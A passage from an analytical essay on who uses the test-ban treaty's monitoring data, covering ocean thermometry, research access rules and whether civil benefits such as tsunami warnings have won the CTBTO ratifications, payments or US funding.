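with L in metres and c, the speed of sound, at 1,500 metres per second. Over 3,000 kilometres, a warming of a hundredth of a degree brings the arrival forward by about five hundredths of a second.

Researchers can detect such a small change only if the same sound crosses the same water years apart. Wenbo Wu and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology used earthquakes off Sumatra that repeatedly break the same patch of fault and produce almost identical waves. Part of the energy crosses the ocean as sound and shakes the ground at Diego Garcia. Seismometers closer to the earthquakes measured the time between the two earthquakes in each matching pair, so any remaining difference in arrival times at Diego Garcia had to come from the water.

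Their 2020 study measured the average temperature along the 3,000-kilometre path with an error of about 0.006°C. The water there warmed substantially more between 2005 and 2015 than earlier estimates suggested. The method covers depths that floating instruments sample sparsely or not at all, but it gives only one average for a long path and works only where suitable earthquakes recur.

The Diego Garcia recordings for that study came from an ordinary seismometer in the open Global Seismographic Network. Wu's team turned to IMS hydrophones later because they can detect sound from smaller and more frequent earthquakes. A conference panel that included Wu (Haralabus, Kusmierczyk-Michulec and colleagues, 2021) listed ocean thermometry among the civil applications of treaty data. The hydrophones can be used this way, but the original discovery is better evidence for the value of open seismology.

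vDEC may have been more important for less famous work. CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* gives whale tracking and machine-learning methods for detecting events as typical projects. Kadri's study of known aircraft crashes suited the scheme well, since it required only recordings from particular places and dates.

### What outsiders give back

The CTBTO itself stands to benefit from supplying free data. Bell told Oleson that the signal a researcher is looking for may be noise to a test monitor, and that better methods of detecting that signal also help monitors find smaller explosions. For example, an algorithm that removes whale song from a recording could reveal a faint explosion that the song had masked.

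CTBTO staff have made this argument at conferences for years, with varying confidence. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018) presents better algorithms and data quality as established benefits, while *Civil and Scientific applications of CTBTO infrasound technology* (2019) says the algorithms "potentially" benefit. Neither abstract gives an example of a method that moved from civil research into test monitoring.

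There are good examples of outside work improving the system, though they mostly came through other channels. One is NET-VISA, the program that member states' experts approved in 2025 as the analysts' new starting point. Nimar Arora and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues published an early version in 2010, before vDEC existed. It compares possible lists of events using Bayes' theorem:

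P(events | detections) ∝ P(detections | events) × P(events)

The last term represents what seismologists know about where and how often earthquakes happen. The middle term gives the probability that each station will detect an event of a given size and location. If several good stations should have recorded an event but did not, the program counts the missing detections as evidence against the event, which is hard to do with simpler methods.

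The CTBTO reports that by 2022 about 10% of the events in the reviewed bulletin had originated with NET-VISA. In a test with one analyst and 24 hours of data, a bulletin that started from NET-VISA contained 10% more events after the analyst reviewed it than the operational bulletin did. This is limited evidence, and the CTBTO said at the time that it needed a larger test.

France's atomic energy commission developed the method behind the infrasound software that entered service in Vienna on 1 July 2022. The method compares recordings from the sensors in an array and keeps signals whose delays fit a single wave crossing the array. Analysts also use it on hydrophone recordings. The French team that improved the San Juan's estimated position also came from the commission. Researchers elsewhere keep improving a community version of FLEXPART, the program used to trace the Fukushima cloud. The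 CTBTO has copied those improvements into its own version.

For an open contest on radioactive xenon, the CTBTO took real IMS readings, added the xenon that imaginary nuclear tests would have released, and defined how to score attempts to separate the two. An exercise in 2022 then compared different approaches. Such a contest is probably the most efficient way to get useful help from outsiders, because everybody works on the same problem and the organisers know the right answer.

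Sharing data with researchers does therefore improve test monitoring, but most of the clear cases involve people who set out to improve it, and the original policy of 2000 already allowed for them. Whale and climate researchers may also help, for instance by finding faults in the data, but their contribution is harder to trace. Natural events help more directly. The Tonga eruption, which was larger than any explosion a government would agree to set off, let the CTBTO check every infrasound station against the same signal.

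### Should anyone be able to download the data?

Seismologists are used to open data. EarthScope, an American research consortium, runs an archive from which anyone can download recordings from thousands of stations without a proposal or contract. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Oleson that researchers in the field have long shared data, though often without common quality standards, and that the CTBTO has helped create them.

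Published results based on vDEC data are hard to check. The authors aren't allowed to pass the recordings on, so a sceptical reader has to apply separately to the CTBTO, which may not consider repeating somebody else's work a viable project. Many journals now ask authors to deposit the data behind a paper, which a vDEC user can't do with raw IMS data. The three-person limit suits a small laboratory better than a large international team.

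Exploratory research is also difficult because applicants must describe the data they need before they have seen them. Noticing an unfamiliar whale song, for example, requires listening to years of recordings. Machine-learning researchers also want large, varied datasets, but the rules allow each project only the data it needs.

The remaining obstacles are legal. By the end of 2022 the CTBTO had built access to its data through the same standard web services that open seismic archives use, but it offered them to national data centres for testing, not to the public. Analysts at those centres can now load open and treaty data into one program, while scientists without authorisation can use only the open data.

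Governments limit access to the data for two main reasons. They want to protect military secrets, because the stations can record submarine accidents and weapons tests. They also fear accusations by private scientists. The treaty leaves it to states to judge suspicious events, and a professor who announces a secret nuclear test can cause a diplomatic crisis without being held responsible for it.

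The second fear has some basis. In May 2010, radioactive xenon and its decay products were detected in South Korea, Japan and Russia. North Korea had announced no nuclear test that year, but in 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer, the Swedish researcher who had called for the Fukushima data to be open, argued that the detections were consistent with a small North Korean test. One group of seismologists later reported evidence of a small explosion on 12 May 2010, but others concluded that the seismic waves looked more like those of an earthquake.

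This episode can support either side. Independent scientists made a serious accusation that probably would not have come from Vienna, but independent scientists were also able to challenge it because they had seismic recordings to examine. Restricting data might prevent some false alarms, but it also makes the remaining ones harder to correct. On balance the case favours openness, especially since so much evidence about nuclear tests is already public. *Providing Data for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Oancea, 2024) describes a repository of more than 100,000 recordings of nuclear explosions, all from open sources and some from IMS stations.

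About 2,000 people in 153 states have accounts, so the data are also less secret than they seem. The confidentiality rules mainly keep the data from people whose governments won't share them. A better argument for caution is that host states operate their own stations and can send less data, as Russia probably did in 2019. A nervous government might do this if everything became public at once.

The loss to science from these restrictions differs between the four technologies. It is smallest for earthquake research, because the open seismic networks are large and include some IMS stations. It is greater for infrasound and radioactivity measurements, where few other networks have the same reach or sensitivity. Some of these data are among those that governments are most nervous about, although ten-year-old recordings of meteors pose no threat.

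Releasing recordings after a delay would deal with much of the problem. Old recordings are nearly as useful as new ones for studying whales or the climate, but far less useful for following a military operation. The 2002 decision to release old seismic data to the International Seismological Centre is a precedent. Governments could let recordings become public automatically after, say, two years, and hold back particular ones for longer.

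Host states can also release data from their own stations without waiting for the other members, as Britain, Australia and the United States did with their hydrophones. Getting 187 governments to agree on a new policy would take much longer, and vDEC still operates under the policy that members approved in 2000.

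## Do the civil uses bring ratifications and payments?

Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO until 2021, wanted scientists to use the data partly because he hoped their governments would then support the treaty. "We are trying to attract more adherence among countries in the developing world," he said in 2015, according to *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data*. The CTBTO still makes this case. Its *Background Information for Parliamentarians on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023) lists equal access to data, training and other benefits among the sources of support for the treaty, and a 2024 brochure describes the network as a billion-dollar investment that also saves lives.

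If civil uses win political support, states that use the data should ratify more readily or pay more reliably than states that don't. Nobody publishes a full list of users, but CTBTO names the 22 states with tsunami warning agreements. They are an imperfect sample, since any signatory can use the data without an agreement, but they cared enough to ask for a dedicated feed.

### Which came first

The ratification dates below come from the CTBTO's annual report for 2025, except Russia's, which the CTBTO no longer lists. Many of the agreement dates are less exact. For nine states, the best public evidence is that Roblin and Kalinowski counted them among the recipients at the end of 2014.

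| State | Ratified | Tsunami agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 1997 | August 2008 |
| Peru | November 1997 | December 2025 |
| France | April 1998 | By end of 2014 |
| Australia | July 1998 | By mid-September 2008 |
| Spain | July 1998 | June 2022 |
| Italy | February 1999 | September 2019 or 2020 |
| Greece | April 1999 | By end of 2014 |
| South Korea | September 1999 | By end of 2014 |
| Türkiye | February 2000 | By end of 2014 |
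| Portugal | June 2000 | Between 2015 and April 2019 |
| Russia | June 2000, withdrawn November 2023 | By end of 2014 |
| Chile | July 2000 | December 2020 |
| Philippines | February 2001 | By mid-September 2008 |
| Venezuela | May 2002 | February 2024 |
| Honduras | October 2003 | Between June 2022 and February 2024 |
| Madagascar | September 2005 | April 2019 |
| Malaysia | January 2008 | By end of 2014 (trial data from 2005) |
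| Indonesia | February 2012 | November 2008 |
| Myanmar | September 2016 | By end of 2014 |
| Thailand | September 2018 | By end of 2014 |
| Cuba | February 2021 | September 2025 |
| United States | Never | By end of 2014 (trial data from 2005) |

Fifteen of the 22 ratified before 2006 and have not withdrawn. Russia ratified in 2000 but later withdrew its ratification. All of these states except Madagascar ratified before the tsunami of December 2004, when there was no warning service to attract them. Madagascar ratified during the trial, but its tsunami warning agreement took effect more than 13 years later, according to CTBTO's *New Tsunami warning agreement with Madagascar*.

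These states may have signed their agreements because they already supported the treaty, rather than coming to support it because of the agreements. France had ratified the treaty more than a decade before it signed its agreement. The CTBTO reported that when France signed, its ambassador, Florence Mangin, said that this "shows the trust we have in the work" of the organization.

The warning service could have influenced at most five of these ratifications: those of Malaysia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Thailand and Cuba. Indonesia signed its agreement on 10 November 2008, the day before it inaugurated its national warning system, according to CTBTO's *Signing of tsunami warning*. It ratified the treaty more than three years later. Myanmar and Thailand also had the data well before they ratified, and Malaysia had them on trial, so the service was not a reward for ratifying. It may still have made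 officials more familiar with the CTBTO and more willing to do it a favour, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

A comparison with other slow ratifiers is more useful. When the member states adopted the standing rule on tsunami data in November 2006, 40 states had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

| | Later had a tsunami agreement | Never had one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified, November 2006 | 5 | 35 |
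| Of these, ratified by end of 2025 | 4 (80%) | 29 (83%) |
| The same, without the states that block entry into force | 4 of 4 | 29 of 31 |

The ratification rates of states with and without agreements are almost the same, and the states with agreements didn't ratify sooner. By the end of January 2012, 15 of the 29 states without agreements had ratified, but only one of the four with agreements, Malaysia, had done so.

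Five states are too few to rule out a modest effect. But the comparison suggests that these four ratifications need no special explanation, because most of the other slow signatories eventually ratified too. Those included seven landlocked countries, among them Burundi, Chad and Moldova, which had no coast to protect from tsunamis. The countries that suffered most in the 2004 tsunami were also slow to ratify. Indonesia took seven years after the disaster, Thailand nearly 14, and Sri Lanka, which has no agreement, more than 18.

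### The reasons they gave

Cuba provides the best evidence for the CTBTO's claim. When it joined in February 2021, its ambassador in Vienna, Loipa Sánchez Lorenzo, said that access to the CTBTO's technologies, data and training "contributed to Cuba's decision to join the CTBT". CTBTO's *Cuba joins the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2021) quotes her as expecting help especially with modelling and preparing for natural disasters.

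The ambassador's statement may have been partly a ceremonial courtesy, and Sánchez Lorenzo also cited disarmament, but it fits Cuba's earlier contact with the CTBTO. Cuba had been an observer there since 2015, and Zerbo made several visits to Havana, where he launched seminars for diplomats and scientists to help Cuba assess whether to join. The tsunami feed was evidently not urgent, since Cuba waited more than four years to sign an agreement for it. The attraction seems to have been the combination of data, equipment and training.

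Malaysia linked the treaty to tsunami warning before ratifying it. In June 2006 the CTBTO held a workshop in Kuala Lumpur to promote ratification in South-East Asia. It covered the benefits of membership and included a visit to the national tsunami centre. CTBTO's *Malaysia hosts workshop on national implementation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that the science minister, Jamaluddin Jarjis, argued that the treaty had to enter into force so that warning centres could use the data.

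Malaysia's centre was already receiving data, but only as a trial, so a minister could reasonably think that a permanent service needed the treaty to be in force. Five months later the member states made the service permanent, although the treaty was still not in force. That was the right decision for people living on the coast, but it removed the minister's argument for ratifying.

Malaysia ratified the treaty in January 2008. CTBTO's *Malaysia ratifies the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) emphasised Malaysia's leading role on disarmament in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, and the radionuclide station the country was building. It did not mention tsunami warning as a reason for ratifying.

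Disarmament is also the main theme in the other three cases. Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, announced in 2010 that the country would start the ratification process, and hoped this would encourage other holdouts. Indonesia was one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, so its decision had diplomatic value that Malaysia's lacked.

CTBTO's *Myanmar ratifies the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) points to the country's earlier commitments against nuclear weapons and mentions civil uses only in the background notes. Aung San Suu Kyi deposited the ratification herself, a few months after her party took office. That change of government explains the timing better than a data feed that was by then at least nearly two years old.

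Thailand's legislature passed a bill to implement the treaty on 14 June 2018, by 174 votes to none with three abstentions. The official summary, the Thai House of Representatives' *La Asamblea Legislativa Nacional aprueba el Proyecto de Ley para la Protección* (2018), describes the benefit to Thailand as a higher standing in nuclear disarmament. It does not mention tsunami data, although advocates of the treaty have cited Thailand as a country that the science attracted.

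A short summary of a bill that mainly protects the CTBTO's staff may leave out much of what Thai legislators thought. But the legislators had little reason to call the monitoring data a benefit of ratifying, because Thailand already had the data, as Pacific Forum (2018) noted in January of that year.

Having the data also did not prompt Thailand to ratify quickly. At a regional workshop that combined appeals to ratify with talks on tsunami warning, a senior Thai nuclear official promised ratification "in the nearest future", according to CTBTO's *Association of Southeast Asian Nations member States called to ratify CTBT*. The workshop took place no later than 2013, when Tibor Tóth, who addressed it as head of the CTBTO, left that post. Thailand ratified in 2018, at least five years after the promise.

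### What signature already buys

Malaysia, Indonesia, Myanmar and Thailand signed the treaty in the 1990s, which gave them a right to the data whether or not they ratified. Cuba did not sign until 2021 and had no right to the data before it joined. It was the only one of these five late ratifiers whose access depended on its decision, and no other clearly named access as a reason.

This is unsurprising, because ratifying gives a state no more access to the data than signing does. Even in Cuba's case, access explains why it signed but not why it ratified on the same day.

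If the data mainly encourage signatures, their effect should appear among new members. Eleven states have signed since November 2006, including Tonga in 2026. Most are small islands or have long coasts, but only Cuba has an agreement to receive data for tsunami warnings. Others may have wanted training or a national data centre, and the cost of joining is low for a small state. Tonga, however, gave nuclear testing as its reason for signing, not the 2022 eruption.

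The CTBTO could try to make the benefits depend on ratification, which is what Brazil and Argentina had in mind when they objected to sharing tsunami data in 2005. But it could withhold only the direct feed and some of the help in using the data, and this would hurt warning centres more than foreign ministries that are reluctant to ratify.

In November 2023, Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the test-ban treaty, although Russia had been receiving tsunami data since at least 2014. The stated purpose was to match the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory, so it kept its tsunami agreement and its access to the rest of the data.

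The civil benefits had no visible effect on Russia's decision to withdraw its ratification. They may have given Russia one more reason to keep its signature, but so did access to the nuclear test monitoring data, which a nuclear power presumably values more.

### India builds its own

India is a harder test of the data's appeal, because it could gain access by signing the treaty. After the 2004 tsunami it instead built its own warning centre, which opened in Hyderabad in 2007. Since 2011 that centre has been one of three official providers of tsunami advisories for the Indian Ocean, alongside the Australian and Indonesian centres. The other two receive IMS data, so India can benefit indirectly.

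India's objections to the treaty concern nuclear weapons. In 1996 it blocked agreement on the text in Geneva, complaining that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. It also objected to making entry into force depend on its own ratification. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has observed a moratorium since. Its rivalry with Pakistan is another obstacle, since each is reluctant to sign before the other, as *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* notes.

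A few more minutes of tsunami warning were never likely to outweigh all this. India is also large and rich enough to buy its own instruments. The benefit would mean more to a poor country with few seismologists, but none of the nine countries blocking the treaty fits that description, except possibly North Korea.

Zerbo hoped that scientific cooperation would lead India to join the exchange of monitoring data and so build trust. But if India got the data before signing the treaty, it would have less to gain from signing. If it had to sign first, it would have to settle its objections before getting the data, too late for the data to help build trust. Joint research and conference invitations avoid this problem because they offer contact without the full data, but they have not been enough to get India to sign.

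### Who pays on time

The CTBTO publishes the names of the states that have paid their assessed contributions, but not the amounts. According to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025), 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full for 2025 by the end of the year, including 15 of the 22 with tsunami agreements (68%) and 89 of the other 165 (54%). CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows a similar gap on 26 July 2026, when 14 of the 22 (64%) and 80 of the others (48%) had paid in full for 2026.

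At first sight this supports the CTBTO's claim. But 22 is a small group, and a difference between two percentages p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ states, has a standard error of

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) ≈ 11 percentage points

for the 2025 figures. The gap of 14 points is only 1.3 times as large, so it could easily be due to chance.

Wealth is a more specific problem. A state can get an agreement only if it has a tsunami centre that UNESCO recognises, with people on duty who can use the recordings. Richer states are more likely to have such a centre and to pay their international bills on time, so wealth could explain both. Membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is a crude measure of wealth, but it is enough to test this explanation. The table uses the 38 members in 2025.

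| Paid in full | With agreement | Without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| For 2025, by 31 December 2025: OECD | 9 of 11 (82%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| For 2025, by 31 December 2025: others | 6 of 11 (55%) | 64 of 138 (46%) |
| For 2026, by 26 July 2026: OECD | 9 of 11 (82%) | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| For 2026, by 26 July 2026: others | 5 of 11 (45%) | 56 of 138 (41%) |

Among OECD members, the states with agreements paid slightly less often than those without. Among the rest, they paid slightly more often. The overall gap appears because half of the states with agreements belong to the OECD, compared with about one in six of the others. If the states without agreements had the same half-and-half mix, their rate for 2025 would be

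½ × 93% + ½ × 46% ≈ 69%

which is one point higher than the rate for states with agreements. The same calculation for July 2026 gives 65% against 64%. CTBTO's list for 23 August adds only Bahrain to the full payers, so it makes no real difference.

South-East Asia shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. All five countries there with agreements paid in full for 2025, and so did five without them: Brunei, Cambodia, landlocked Laos, Singapore and Viet Nam.

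A better test would follow the same states before and after they signed a tsunami agreement. The two latest cases differ. By the end of 2025, a few weeks after signing, Peru had paid only part of that year's contribution, but by July it had paid for 2026 in full. Cuba signed in September 2025 but had paid nothing for that year by the end of December and nothing for 2026 by late August. Chile, Honduras and Venezuela, which signed between 2020 and 2024, had also paid nothing for either year by those dates. An agreement therefore does not guarantee prompt payment, though sanctions or tight budgets may explain some of the delays, and late payment does not prove that a government undervalues the data.

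Canada pays because membership requires it. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's assessed contribution to CTBTO Vienna International Centre* (2026) records a payment of about 7.8 million Canadian dollars in January 2026 and describes it as legally binding and "non-discretionary". Canada also expects membership to further its foreign policy and give it an international voice. It has a long Pacific coast but pays without having a tsunami agreement. Many reliable payers probably think the same way, and if so, another civil application would hardly affect their contributions.

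### A frozen budget

Members paid a smaller share of their contributions in 2025, even as two more states signed tsunami agreements. The CTBTO, which budgets in both dollars and euros, had collected 84.3% of the dollar contributions by the end of the year, down from 95.4% a year earlier, and 83.5% of the euro contributions, down from 93.4%. If the contributions due equalled the budget, about $12.8 million and €9.5 million remained unpaid. The United States had paid only part of its share, so the fall is weak evidence of how the other members value the data.

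The member states also froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 total of $139.3 million ($81.5 million plus €57.8 million, at the CTBTO's budget rate of one euro to the dollar). With inflation at 2% to 3%, this is a real cut of roughly $3 million to $4 million, when much of the monitoring equipment needs replacing.

The states were more generous with money they had already paid, giving up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023. Of the $12.4 million, $9.9 million went to station upkeep and $2.3 million to training and equipment for national users. This support helped the CTBTO manage with a frozen budget.

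But the upkeep money serves nuclear test monitoring as much as any civil use. CTBTO attributes the decision to financial pressures and the need for resilience, and gives no sign that tsunami warning or science persuaded anyone. The $2.3 million is closer to what Zerbo had in mind, since it pays for benefits that developing countries can see. Members were willing to pay for such benefits, but that doesn't show that the benefits bring in money.

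The budget might have fallen further without the civil uses. Comparing states cannot rule this out, because if weather services and universities help defend the CTBTO in many countries at once, they would protect every state's contribution and the figures would not show the effect. Still, nobody has pointed to a budget debate in which weather services or universities defended the organization.

### Stations, gifts and a way into ministries

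If using the data every day gives an agency a reason to keep its own station running, the effect should be especially clear in Indonesia. In 2024 the country's foreign minister, Retno Marsudi, called its six IMS seismic stations very useful for tsunami warning, according to BAPETEN, its nuclear regulator.

Yet at least two of those stations had stopped sending data to Vienna, and restoring them in 2025 took money from Italy and the European Union. CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) says the recordings also go to Indonesian institutions and strengthen the national tsunami warning system. Under the treaty, Indonesia should have paid to run the stations itself. Indonesia clearly valued them, but that was not enough to keep them all working.

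Indonesia also did not conclude a facility agreement until 2025, 17 years after it began receiving tsunami data. These agreements set out the legal terms for maintaining the monitoring stations and exempt equipment from taxes and customs duties. Only 50 of the 89 states that host monitoring facilities have signed such an agreement or arrangement.

Voluntary contributions give the CTBTO's claim a little more support. In 2025, 13 states gave money or help in kind, and all but Kazakhstan belong to the OECD. Six of the 11 OECD members with tsunami agreements contributed, compared with six of the 27 without, a difference that wealth alone does not explain.

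Another possible explanation is that countries with strong technical institutes are more likely both to use the data and to have something to give. France and South Korea both have such institutes. France supplied software for checking data quality and lent a xenon detector, while South Korea helped with the logistics of an inspection exercise. Italy's help for the Indonesian stations is the only gift here with an obvious link to tsunamis. Japan's donation after Fukushima remains a clearer case of a country giving money out of gratitude.

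The civil benefits may be most useful for getting meetings, which can put a neglected treaty on a government's agenda. Foreign and defence ministries handle arms control, and in many countries they have more pressing concerns than a test ban they already support. Disaster warning and research give the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, a reason to meet other parts of the government. In 2025 he met science ministers from Cuba, Malaysia and Nigeria, Fiji's minister for lands and mineral resources, and the Tongan minister responsible for meteorology and disaster management. Tonga ratified the treaty the following year, though practical help may not have been the deciding factor.

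This kind of influence can be worthwhile even if it is too small to show in a table of 187 states. In 2015 the CTBTO spent about $3 million of its $130 million budget on outreach, training and capacity building, and verification would have required some of that spending anyway. A new signature, or a station that keeps running because its staff can repair it, may justify the expense.

Thailand may soon give better evidence of goodwill than its late ratification. It hosts two stations, paid its 2025 and 2026 contributions in full, and in July 2026 offered to co-host a regional workshop in 2027, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs meets with the Executive Secretary* (2026). The Office of Atoms for Peace's *MHESI and CTBTO Strengthen Partnership to Advance Thailand as a Regional Hub* (2026) reports that Thailand's science ministry and Floyd discussed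 a regional hub for disaster warning data and a CTBTO training centre on the same day. If Thailand pays for these itself, it will be a rare case of interest in civil data bringing the CTBTO more than a country already owed it.

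## The United States: paying for monitoring without ratifying the treaty

A comparison of 187 signatories counts Tuvalu and the United States equally, though the United States is supposed to pay more than a fifth of the CTBTO's budget. The United States is also the hardest test of the idea that civil uses win support. It has a tsunami warning agreement but has never ratified the treaty. If American politicians valued the civil uses enough to pay for them, there should be some sign of it in nearly 30 years of argument over the treaty and its costs.

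### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton signed the treaty on the first day it was open for signature, with the pen that Kennedy had used for the 1963 test ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but on 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted in favour and 51 against.

Opponents of the treaty doubted that the monitoring network could detect very small or muffled tests. They also thought the United States might one day have to test its weapons to be sure they still worked. Supporters thought the network was good enough, and argued that a ban would hold back other countries' weapons more than America's.

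Tsunami warning played no part in the debate, but the CTBTO did not offer it until 2005, so the vote is weak evidence about the value of civil uses. The years since then provide better evidence. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification, but no president has brought the treaty back for a second vote.

### The arrears of the 2000s

The Bush administration opposed the treaty but chose to keep funding its sensor network and withhold money for on-site inspections, according to internal documents reported by the Arms Control Association. Starting in 2002, it withheld about $800,000 a year from annual dues of about $23 million, saying it doubted that inspections would work.

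By May 2007 the United States owed a much larger sum, $38 million, or about 20 months' dues, and had lost its vote in the Preparatory Commission, according to The Washington Times (2007). Neglect was part of the cause. The State Department had asked Congress for only $14 million in 2006, citing across-the-board cuts. It meant to ask for more the next year but missed a deadline for revising its figures. Congress approved $14 million, but the United States did not send the money to Vienna in time to keep its vote.

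The officials who were relaxed about the debt argued that the United States might need to test again, that the monitoring system could not stop other countries from cheating, and that a signatory would keep receiving the data whether or not it paid. The last point is a serious weakness in the position of the CTBTO, which could take away America's vote and stop hiring Americans but had no practical way to withhold the data from intelligence analysts or tsunami centres.

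Intelligence officials and some civil servants wanted the United States to pay its dues. They said that only the CTBTO could put stations in places such as China and Iran, which would never admit American instruments. One official also wanted American "eyes and ears" inside the organization. CTBTO officials warned that other countries might copy the United States and withhold their dues. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that the debt would delay the 80 stations still to be built. He also said that a station near Yellowknife, in Canada, had detected the radioactive traces that proved North Korea's 2006 test was nuclear.

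Nobody quoted in the Washington Times article mentioned tsunamis, although the centre in Hawaii had been receiving IMS data for nearly two years and the member states had made the service permanent six months earlier. Congressional officials told the paper that only a few people on Capitol Hill knew about the arrears. Civil users, who don't appear in the article, could have helped to make the arrears more widely known.

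One likely reason is that the data's users and funders work in different parts of the government. The tsunami centres that use the data belong to the weather service, part of the Commerce Department, while the State Department requests the money for the CTBTO.

### The gifts of 2011

Under Obama, the United States pledged unusually large voluntary contributions. In 2011 it pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild the Crozet hydroacoustic station, which later supplied the second bearing on the San Juan. Weeks earlier it had pledged $8.9 million in equipment and services from American agencies. The two pledges totaled up to $34.4 million, or about a year and a half of dues at the 2007 rate. By comparison, the European Union reports giving just over €36 million in voluntary contributions since 2006.

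The United States was also running the largest number of monitoring facilities, 39 of the planned 337, and had volunteered to pay the operating costs of all 39, according to the CTBTO.

In its announcement, the CTBTO explained both gifts by the need to detect nuclear tests. The new station would complete the monitoring of the oceans "for any sign of a nuclear explosion". The $8.9 million was for better detection of radioactive particles and gases, better seismic methods and support for auxiliary stations. The announcement doesn't mention the network's civil value, although it came within months of the Japanese tsunami and the Fukushima accident, when doing so would have been easy and popular.

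### Congress tries to fund only the sensors

In 2017 two Republicans, Representative Joe Wilson and Senator Tom Cotton, introduced bills to stop all American funding for the CTBTO except the International Monitoring System. The House adopted Wilson's version by voice vote as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission Verification Regime at Risk* (2017). An earlier pair of bills had followed a September 2016 UN Security Council resolution supporting the treaty. The timing suggests that the sponsors objected to the treaty but thought the sensors worth keeping without it.

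The separation would not have worked well, because the bills did not mention the International Data Centre. The United States would have been paying to collect signals but not to analyse them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made this its main objection. It also quoted a G7 foreign ministers' statement, joined by Trump's secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, praising the system's "substantive and reliable data on the nuclear tests conducted by North Korea". It argued that an independent body can confirm what American instruments find, and that other governments trust evidence they can examine for themselves. It warned that cutting part of the organization would weaken the rest, including its ability to hire scientists.

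Opponents of the cut overlooked a good argument, that crippling the data centre could also have interrupted the IMS data it sends to tsunami centres in Hawaii and Alaska. Senators from those two states might have cared more about that than about seismic records of North Korean tests.

The White House did not share the sponsors' aim. *No Reductions in Trump Budget to U.S. Funding for IAEA, CTBTO* (Tabirian, 2017) reported that its fiscal 2018 budget did not reduce U.S. funding for the CTBTO. This was even though the money comes from an account for non-proliferation, counter-terrorism and demining that the same budget would have cut by almost $200 million, to $312.8 million, according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

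An article from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that arms control agreements fail to punish those who break them and that the United States should therefore rethink its commitments to the CTBTO. Civil benefits such as better tsunami data would not address this objection.

### Counting the reasons

The table counts each argument described above, for or against, once per episode. It excludes the Hudson article, which is not tied to a particular decision.

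| Episode | Detecting or verifying tests | Other reasons | Tsunami warning or science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote, 1999 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Inspection money withheld, 2002 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrears, 2007 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Voluntary gifts, 2011 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Funding bills, 2017 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 0 |

Someone else might divide the arguments differently and count 10 or 15 in the first column, but the last column would still have none. The first two rows are weak evidence because they date from before the tsunami service, so the other three are a fairer test.

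An argument that changed votes or funding in Washington would probably have appeared in at least one of the accounts, if only because the CTBTO's defenders needed every argument they could find. Still, the accounts come from people who follow arms control, and they may have ignored a weather official who spoke up. Newspapers would also have missed anything the weather service said privately.

### What Washington budgeted and paid in 2025 and 2026

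Congress approved the funding for fiscal 2026 on 3 February 2026. The law gives the State Department and related programmes $50.07 billion, more than five times what President Trump had requested, according to a Congressional Research Service report (2025, since updated).

The CTBTO's exact share is hard to find. The law's explanatory statement, *Division B-National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026* (Senate Appropriations Committee), provides $870 million for the non-proliferation account, including $95 million for the International Atomic Energy Agency, $265 million for destroying conventional weapons and $13 million for an initiative on AI safety and security. Its table has no line for the CTBTO, so the State Department seems to decide the amount. An undated Exchange Monitor article put the usual US contribution at roughly $32 million a year,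 and 22% of the CTBTO's 2025 budget would be about $31 million.

The fiscal 2027 request in the State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) does not give a separate figure either, but it shows the advantage of being in a security account.

| Account | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation, counter-terrorism and demining | $870 million | $745 million | −14% |
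| Dues to international organisations | $1,389 million | $292 million | −79% |
| Dues for international peacekeeping | $1,231 million | 0 | −100% |

The CTBTO's funding would be under much greater threat if it came from the second account, as it does for many UN bodies. The CTBTO is grouped with the security programmes because its job is to detect nuclear tests. A 14% cut to that account could still fall heavily on one recipient, since $290 million would have to cover all the arms control and non-proliferation work.

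An appropriation is also no guarantee of payment. At the end of 2025 the CTBTO listed the United States among the states that had paid only part of that year's contribution. The list gives no amounts, but the overall collection rates set a lower limit on what it paid. Members had left 15.7% of the dollar contributions and 16.5% of the euro contributions unpaid. If the American share was 22% and every other country had paid in full, the United States would have paid

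(22 − 15.7) / 22 ≈ 29%

of its dollar bill and, by the same calculation, 25% of its euro bill. Other countries owed money too, so the true figures must be higher. The United States also appears among the CTBTO's voluntary donors for 2025, so in the same year it gave extra help and fell short on its regular dues.

The United States had paid nothing towards its 2026 CTBTO contribution by 23 August. In late July it was on neither the list of states that had paid in full nor the list of those that had paid in part, and it was still missing from the CTBTO's list of 23 August. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, and Washington often pays international organisations late in the calendar year, so its absence in August could mean either that it will pay late or that it has decided not to pay. A list from December would be much better evidence.

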